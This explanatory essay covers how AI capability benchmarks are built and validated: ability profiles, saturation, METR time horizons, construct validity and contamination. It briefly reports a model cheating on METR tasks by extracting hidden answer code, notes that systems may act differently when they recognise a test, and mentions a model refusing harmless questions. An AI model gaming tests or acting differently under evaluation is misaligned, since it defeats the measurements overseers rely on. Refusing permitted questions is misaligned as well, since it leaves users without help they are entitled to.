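A test might include the question "In a population in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, 9% of people have a disorder that requires two copies of a gene variant. What share carry exactly one copy?" The variant's frequency is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3, so the answer is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$. Under the rubrics, the question requires level 4 in natural sciences, about level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, since solving it means applying a known procedure.

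Suppose two systems have the same average ability on these scales. One is knowledgeable and the other is better at reasoning. A simple formula in the supplement turns each gap between ability and demand into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-(a-d)})$:

| | Demand | Knowledgeable system | Reasoning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 4 | Ability 5, so 73% | Ability 2, so 12% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | Ability 3, so 73% | Ability 4.5, so 92% |
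| Logical reasoning | 1 | Ability 3, so 88% | Ability 4.5, so 97% |
| **Ordinary average** | | **78%** | **67%** |
| **Geometric mean** | | **78%** | **47%** |
| **Lowest value** | | **73%** | **12%** |

The method of combining the three probabilities hardly affects the prediction for the knowledgeable system, but it changes the prediction for the reasoning system from 12% to as much as 67%. No single method can be right for every question, because one ability can compensate for another on some questions but not on others. A system that has never heard of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium might still derive it by reasoning about how genes combine, but it couldn't derive the name of a drug that way.

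Zhou and colleagues found that a compromise between the ordinary average and the geometric mean predicted best. But the formula averages over all 18 scales, which dilutes the effect of a serious weakness. If both systems were certain to meet the other 15 demands, the geometric means would rise to 96% and 88%, even though one system probably doesn't know the genetics.

### Predicting thousands of answers

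The main predictor is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees, trained separately for each model. It learns from the model's past results how an item's 19 ratings relate to success, instead of using a rule fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues measured its accuracy by how often it gave a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average success rate for every item.

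On new items from familiar tasks, the random forest using demand ratings scored 0.84. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text of each question did equally well, but its probabilities were off by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 1 for the random forest. When the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, the random forest scored 0.81, the fine-tuned model 0.79 and a third predictor based on word meanings 0.74. When they left out whole benchmarks, the random forest's score fell to 0.75, and the other two fell considerably more.

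This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over between tests. But 0.75 still means that the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order, and some of the held-out benchmarks resembled those it was trained on. At least three of the 20 are meant to test reasoning about the timing of events, so when one is left out, similar benchmarks remain in the training data.

### Scales that new models don't move

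Zhou and colleagues point out that factors and estimated item difficulties can shift when the group of models changes. In ADeLe, an item's level comes from the rubric, and a model's ability is estimated from its own answers. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural sciences would therefore stay the same if a developer released fifty stronger models. Testers can also add items at levels 7 or 8 with little effect on old results, because the older models' curves already predict that they would fail most of those items.

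Zhou and colleagues go further and call the abilities completely independent of other tasks. Their own supplement gives a reason to doubt this. A system that is excellent at logic and poor at science would solve nearly all the level-4 logic items in a battery if they needed no science. If the items all needed level-4 science too, the method would still keep them, because no demand exceeds 4, but the system would fail most of them. Its estimated logical ability would be much lower, although the scale is the same. Replacing GPT-4o with another rater could also shift the demand levels.

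### The choice of 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues chose the scales by judgement. They started from an earlier list of 14 abilities, based on research on people, animals and AI. They kept seven that apply to language models, divided some of them after several rounds of discussion, and added the knowledge and extraneous scales. Two abilities count as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a high level of one but not the other.

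They argue that choosing scales from the data would have been worse. Before models with built-in step-by-step reasoning appeared, reasoning scales might not have distinguished models well, and a list derived from those earlier models could have omitted these scales. This is a fair argument for including more scales than current data require, but it can't show that the list is complete. The battery consists of separate text questions in English with checkable answers. It doesn't cover vision or navigation, and it can't test whether a system remembers next week what it learned today.

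Zhou and colleagues describe the list as a catalogue for others to extend. One direction is to measure *propensities*, or how a system tends to behave rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) does this, and uses the demand ratings to estimate the risk of a bad answer before a model produces one. A co-author of the original paper argues in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that such measures could help test whether AI systems are safe, but acknowledges a likely bias in the method's favour.

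### Long tasks

Volume is the scale most relevant to long tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning models don't really reason, because they fail on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the number of discs grows. In the ADeLe ratings, the reasoning demands of these puzzles stay at middling levels, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to volume. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, so a system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without an error 36% of the time. Following a long plan without error could also be considered part of reasoning, but ADeLe separates the two by definition, since it rates length on its own scale.

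Tasks for agents are harder to rate in advance. The instruction "fix the bug that crashes the program" could require level 1 or level 5 in logical reasoning, depending on code that the rater hasn't seen. An early mistake can make later steps harder, and a tool in the harness can remove a demand. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers because such answers are difficult to grade, and left agents for later versions.

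### A profile or one number

The two systems in the genetics example have the same average ability, so a single score would predict the same result for both. A profile also shows what to fix and which system to use for each question. These advantages depend on whether the separate scales add information.

One comparison in the supplement can be used to test this. GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and a predictor used only that rating.

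| Information used | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings predicts better than the single difficulty rating, by 0.11 on familiar tasks but only 0.05 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, six ratings do almost as well as nineteen. For o1 on these benchmarks, the single difficulty rating and a full set of ratings by DeepSeek-V3 both scored 0.67. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models to a shortage of very hard items. They also warn against dropping scales, because the most useful ones differed between model families.

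Averaging the 18 abilities into one score would also have the same weighting problem as Hendrycks and colleagues' total, and the Sally–Anne example shows that levels on different scales aren't equivalent. A single index can still be useful for tracking progress over time, but the profile is a better guide to whether a particular system can do a particular job, provided that the items test the abilities the job needs at the levels it requires.

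## When a test becomes too easy

An item that demands level 2 of an ability shows almost nothing about a system at level 5, because the system is nearly certain to get it right. If most of a test consists of such items, the leading systems all score close to 100% and the test no longer distinguishes between them. This is called *saturation*, and it can affect every kind of test described so far, even adaptive tests, which eventually run out of hard items.

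### The loss of information

Take 100 items like those in the earlier example, with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. Systems of different ability would get these results:

| Ability $\theta$ | Expected right answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 95.3 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 1.34 |

On average, a system at $\theta = 1$ answers 32 more items correctly than one at $\theta = 0$, so the test easily distinguishes them. A system at $\theta = 4$ averages less than one more correct answer than a system at $\theta = 3$, and about a quarter of the time both would get a perfect score. Measuring the system at $\theta = 4$ as precisely as this test measures the one at $\theta = 0$ would take about 10,000 of these items.

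Single items can become useless in the same way. Before fitting their model of answer-key errors, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items (8% of the total) because every model except the reward models gave the same answer, usually the right one. Such items raise the models' scores without helping to rank them.

### Mastery, consistency and wrong answer keys

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models' scores must be too close to distinguish statistically, and they must be near the highest score that models can reach in practice. If the five best models all score about 30% on a set of research problems, only the first condition holds. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*, and a new kind of model may end it.

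Systems can saturate a benchmark without having mastered the ability it is named after. Adults would saturate a test of one-digit addition, which is good evidence that they have mastered one-digit addition but not arithmetic as a whole. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the test is valid, because it then means that systems can do the task. Saturation is a problem when the items cover only the easy part of the construct.

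A score of 97% on a single run also doesn't show whether a system's errors are random or it always fails the same items. If the errors are random, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. Repetition won't help if the system always fails the same items.

Scores can also level off because of errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and the scores of several excellent systems may stall there. A system that scores 97% must have given at least two wrong answers that happen to match the key. Akhtar and colleagues mention a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

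### How common saturation is

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compared the best score on each benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. They divided the gap by an estimate of the noise and turned the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of items. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%, $S$ is 0.93 for a benchmark of 100 items and 0.48 for one of 10,000.

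The usual formula for sampling noise has $n$ where this one has $\sqrt{n}$. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but it greatly overstates the noise. With the usual formula, a gap of three points on 10,000 items would be more than eight standard errors, and $S$ would be practically zero. When they tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five ranging from "very low" to "very high".

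Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of these reached at least 0.9. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is only rough, because the index depends on the noise formula and tests only the first condition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnating at a low level.

The comparisons between types of benchmark are more useful:

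| Feature | Finding |
|---|---|
| Secret items | No clear difference between 4 private and 56 public benchmarks |
| Answer format | No clear difference between 28 with fixed options and 31 with open answers |
| Items made from templates | No significant difference between 14 with templates and 46 without |
| Several languages | Less saturation, but these benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
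| Items chosen by experts | Less saturation at comparable ages |
| Age | 43% saturated among those under two years old, 55% among those over five |
| Number of items | Less saturation in larger benchmarks |

Four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The age trend was not statistically significant on its own, although age and size were the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together. The effect of size is partly built into the index, as the example with 100 and 10,000 items shows. Expert selection looks promising, but Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as one example of a durable benchmark, and systems have since largely solved its first two versions.

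### The floor beneath a high score

Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure a model's "ceiling", meaning what it can do at its best, and ignore its "floor", meaning what it does every time. Their test of easy tasks, described at the start, measures both. They ran each item six times. If a model is right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all right is

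$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

A model that is right five times out of six therefore gets 83% for the item on the ordinary score but only $5/15$, or 33%, on this one. Multiplying the results for the four variants in a family gives the strictest score, shown in the last column below.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All four tries on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
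| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The strict score separates models that look alike on a single try. Gemini 4 Carbon is 2 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 12 points behind in the last, though the margins of error also grow, from under 2 points to about 5. Being able to solve very hard problems evidently doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, since Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, came only ninth of the 18 models.

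Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they get at least one of the sixteen answers right in almost every family. But a model that can solve three variants may still be unable to solve the fourth. GPT-6.2 Astra's results fit this pattern. It solved 97.9% of items at least once in four tries and 97.5% every time, so hardly any items had mixed results. It almost never solved about 11 of the 544 items, and these account for nearly all the families it failed. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from items that a model failed on all six runs and half from items with mixed results.

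Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models miscounted overlapping objects, for example, or misjudged where an arrow pointed. More reasoning helped little with these items. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

The study doesn't show that people are more consistent. Four people each tried the original item of every family once and got 90.8% of their answers right. If people's errors were random, someone with that accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on repeated attempts or on the variants, so nobody knows the real figure.

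### Harder, secret and renewed items

Testers can remedy saturation by writing harder items, but these measure weaker systems less precisely. A hundred items with a difficulty of 4 would bring the standard error for the system at $\theta = 4$ back down to 0.13, but the error for the system at $\theta = 0$ would rise to 1.34. Older and weaker systems would all score close to zero. To measure progress over several years, testers have to keep items at every level of difficulty. Fewer people are also able to check the answer key for harder items.

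Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 test items secret, which helps stop models from training on them. But secrecy doesn't make the items harder, so a private test still saturates when models improve.

Testers can also renew the items regularly. Akhtar and colleagues recommend this and suggest deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. They mention Dynabench, which keeps collecting new items as models improve. But 80% on this year's items and 80% on last year's may reflect different abilities, unless testers have placed both sets on a common scale. The standard for an easy task may also change. Kelly and colleagues expect people will eventually count difficult mathematics among the things a model should get right every time.

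### A scale in units of human time

A percentage can't go above 100, but other scales have no fixed top. One is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals try a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

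$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes. The 50% time horizon is the length at which $p$ is one half, so it equals $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta = 0.6$. Each doubling of task length lowers its log odds of success by 0.6, so it succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes and its 99% horizon about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many very short tasks and would be sensitive to broken ones. If 2% of tasks were impossible to complete, no agent could reach 99% at any length. The 50% horizon therefore shows little about how long a task an agent can complete reliably.

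A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and as on the easy tasks, failures tend to be concentrated in particular items. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when a task was run repeatedly, every run had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a model that treats runs as independent.

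Nguyen and Fithian describe the method as a form of item response theory that uses human time as a proxy for an item's difficulty. The time a task takes people does not change when new AI systems arrive, whereas difficulties estimated only from AI systems' answers can. Testers can also extend the scale by adding longer tasks. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

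### Where the long tasks run out

Any set of tasks has a longest one, even though the scale itself may have no upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, had 228 tasks, including 31 estimated to take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Soon afterwards, METR (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. METR warns on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

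With so few long tasks, a handful of doubtful results can change the estimate enormously. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
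| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure, but an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but they still report that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because having four people try a month-long task takes four months of skilled work, and some of them may fail.

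The steps on the scale are also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line. The curve is based on the January tasks, so it doesn't show whether a step from one week to two is larger or smaller than the earlier ones.

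### Whether a new test measures the same thing

METR's change of tasks in January shows how much a replacement can alter the results. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then estimated the horizons of existing models again:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
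| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. Most of the differences are within the margins of error, and a change of testing software explains a small part of them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating.

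Longer tasks may also require different abilities. A four-minute task might involve looking up a fact. METR's typical example of a task that takes hours is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem, so the agent has to remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes. On the demand scales of the previous section, such a task has a higher volume and may well need more reasoning too. A step near the top of the time scale therefore needn't reflect the same ability as a step near the bottom, even though both are measured in minutes.

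The November update adds tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are reasonable to test and far from saturated. But people have to grade the designs, so the scores also depend on the graders' standards. A gain in judgment also may not be equivalent to any number of hours of programming.

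Choosing items because current models fail them also changes what a test measures. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematical and reasoning items and best on visual ones, while models showed the opposite pattern. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. A test built from the failures of today's models will contain many visual items, and one built from the failures of later models may contain something else. Consistency scoring can also change what a test measures. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points on the strict score because it sometimes refused harmless questions, which is unrelated to its ability to count.

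Testers can check for such changes by giving the old and new tests to the same systems. Zhu compared newer benchmarks that imitate paid work with older academic ones and found that the newer ones formed no separate factor, which suggests they largely measure the same thing as the older ones. But this check works only for systems the old test can still separate. The strongest systems have nearly identical scores on the old test, so testers can't use those scores to confirm that the new test ranks these systems by the same ability.

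Small changes can also add up when a test is replaced repeatedly. Suppose each new test correlates at 0.9 with the one before, and is related to earlier tests only through it. The sixth test would then correlate at $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ with the first.

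## What would show that a score measures general intelligence

A new test that correlates perfectly with the one it replaces may still not measure general intelligence, because the old test may never have measured it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures what its makers intend, and the same benchmark can be valid under one of their main theories and invalid under another.

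### Three theories of validity

A multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation if pupils' results on the two agree closely. Intelligence tests can't be validated this way because no outside measure of intelligence is good enough to compare them with. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed using a *nomological network*, the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable events. For example, a theory of anxiety might predict that people with high scores on an anxiety test sweat more after failing an exam and seem tense to their friends, and that the scores are unrelated to social class. Confirmed predictions support the interpretation of the scores. If the predictions keep failing, the tester can no longer claim that the test measures anxiety.

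People can come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. They accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, then trusted it over touch because it gave more regular results and fitted the theory of heat. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar history for the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for the explanation in the child's study skills or the teachers' bias.

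A network is convincing only to people who accept the theory behind it. For example, if scores on a benchmark rise steadily with the amount of practice a system has had on similar tasks, that is compatible with Legg and Hutter's definition, which depends only on how well an agent performs. Under Chollet's definition, it is a reason to think that the benchmark measures skill instead of intelligence.

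The psychologist Samuel Messick developed a unified view of validity, best known from a 1989 book chapter. *Validity* (Messick, 1987) argues that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it requires many lines of evidence. Testers have to justify both the interpretation and the use of a score, so the consequences of using it matter too. If a government approved AI systems based on one benchmark and developers then neglected everything the benchmark left out, that would count against using the score for approval.

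Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offered a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations may be evidence of this, but validity doesn't consist of correlations. The claim "this benchmark measures general intelligence" can therefore fare quite differently under the three theories:

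| Situation | Cronbach and Meehl | Messick | Borsboom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small skills produce the scores, and the scores predict success on many other tasks | Supported, unless the theory also says there is a single cause | Supported for uses that the evidence covers | False, because no single attribute causes the scores |
| One ability causes the scores, but nobody has tested any predictions | Not yet supported | Not yet supported | True, though nobody knows it |
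| One ability causes the scores, the predictions hold, and a hospital relies on the score alone to choose a diagnostic system | Supported | The interpretation is supported, but this use needs evidence of its own | True |

Borsboom and colleagues' condition is the hardest to check, because Thomson's model of many small skills fits the same correlations as a model of a single ability. Researchers could investigate by giving an AI model extra training in mathematics and seeing whether its scores in history and drawing also improve. A broad improvement would suggest a shared cause, while an improvement in mathematics alone would suggest separate abilities.

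### Kinds of evidence

*Content evidence* shows whether a test's items cover the construct. The AIME, an American mathematics contest often used to test language models, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that results on such problems wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers. Content evidence is especially hard to get for general intelligence because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from.

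Testers also look at how scores on different tests relate. Kearns gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical ability, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. This agreement is called *convergent evidence*. The two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz, which is called *discriminant evidence*. Without it, the two tests may only measure how good a model is at benchmarks.

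A test of general intelligence should correlate with both mathematics and geography, so discriminant evidence for it has to show that scores don't depend on things unrelated to ability, such as the answer format. Cronbach and Meehl show how to use correlations to set rough limits on how much of a test's variance is relevant to the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose that creativity, by definition, doesn't depend on knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variance in its scores is irrelevant to creativity, so at most 84% is relevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then $0.60^2$, or 36%, is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share.

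*Predictive evidence* shows whether scores predict later outcomes. For example, a study could test whether a model's benchmark scores in March predict the share of freelance projects it completes successfully in June.

### What researchers have found

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide evidence of validity. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed 445. Only 53.4% of the 445 presented any evidence of construct validity, even though the standard was lenient and a suggestion that the design captured what users want could count. About 35% compared the benchmark with similar ones. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

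Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Psychologists often do no better with tests for people. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

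*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* collected convergent and discriminant evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities and 39 meant to measure safety. It dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to output format, then compared how the rest ranked the models. The rankings from two reasoning benchmarks often agreed no better than those from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Summarisation was the only capability that the rankings distinguished from the others.

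Individual answers supported the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted a one-parameter response model twice, once with a single ability per system and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used each version to predict answers they had held back, and scored the predictions on a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5. Separate abilities improved the score by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by only 0.011 for reasoning paired with knowledge. The improvement was 0.062 when they paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of *not* refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference between abilities.

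When models that score higher on knowledge benchmarks also score higher on reasoning benchmarks, it is hard to measure reasoning separately from knowledge. This correlation would be expected if both kinds of benchmark measured a general ability, but differences in model size or developers' budgets could also produce it.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks seems to come from how testers score them, which is harder to reconcile with a general ability. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers estimated how much a shared concept and a shared scoring format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, it was 0.526 for format and slightly negative for concept.

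A test's label can also misdescribe what the test measures. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

Structural and predictive evidence can also conflict, as they did in Zhu's study of benchmarks that imitate paid work. The structural test found no separate factor for these benchmarks, because the second factor came to 0.91 and had to exceed 1.57, a level that random data would rarely reach. But in the predictive test, which hid one benchmark at a time, three factors did slightly better than a simple average, at least with linear methods.

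The verdicts differ partly because 96 model configurations are few for detecting a second factor but enough to detect a small improvement in prediction. The improvement was at least as large for the eight benchmarks that don't imitate paid work. So a single average misses some structure, but there is no good evidence of a distinct ability for paid work. Zhu adds that hiding all four work benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test, because when only one was hidden, the other three helped to predict it.

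### Scores that rise without the ability

*Contamination* occurs when test items appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's 100 questions but has memorised the answers to 40. Its expected score is $40 + 0.6 \times 60 = 76$. If every model gains about the same amount, the ranking hardly changes, but claims about the models' level of ability and progress do. Zhu mentions a price index for AI built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the models in almost the same order (correlation 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

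Outsiders often have to take developers' word that a model wasn't trained on a test's problems. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and that both OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the test, kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The public had little basis for checking whether it kept that promise, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke it.

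Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test, as some people suspect they do with the software repair tasks in SWE-bench. This isn't obviously cheating, since practice can improve real ability. Cronbach and Meehl cite a criterion from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen: if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test is still a valid measure of how well they function at school, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor one. For AI, the equivalent check would be whether a model trained on SWE-bench-like tasks also gets better at repairing software that looks quite different.

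Selective reporting raises scores without any training. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on a benchmark with a standard error of 2 points and publishes only the best result, the published score will be about 3 points too high on average. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said of its Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks.

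Kearns also notes that paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically. Even when the average score barely changes, scores on individual items can change much more. Reynolds describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark items. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the overall score was 0.7 percentage points, but the median of the average change per item was 6.8, because gains on some items mostly cancelled losses on others. This result is compatible with a claim about average performance, but not with a claim that the model ignores irrelevant information.

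Tests of agents have further weak points. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks. In another study, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

A system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

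### From test scores to paid work

Researchers can test whether scores carry over to real work by giving systems actual jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of projects that freelancers had done for pay. A project counts as a success if judges find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

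These results are limited, but they agree with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 also leads GPT-6 Astra. The Remote Labor Index has much stronger content evidence than an exam for claims about freelance projects. It is weaker evidence about jobs that involve colleagues, changing goals or months of accumulated knowledge.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a trial of the two models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score nearly the same on the Capabilities Index.

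A gap of 17 points looks like a serious failure of the index, but an index can predict well on the whole and still miss by this much for a particular pair. Suppose work scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and an index explains 77% of their variance, as the simple average did for the work benchmarks in Zhu's study. The difference between two models with the same index score then has a standard deviation of

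$$20 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.23} \approx 14 \text{ points}.$$

A gap of at least 17 points would occur in about one such pair in five, so the trial doesn't refute the index. But it shows that equal scores on the index are poor evidence of equal performance at work.

None of the six models in the trial met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. An index can rank models without showing whether any of them meets such a standard.

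### Why separate findings may not combine

People often use several studies to connect a benchmark to real work. Reynolds argues that such inferences do not *compose*, meaning that good evidence for each step doesn't guarantee good evidence for the whole chain. For example, if one study shows that a model knows the law and another shows that lawyers catch its mistakes, the two together may not be good evidence that the finished work is reliable.

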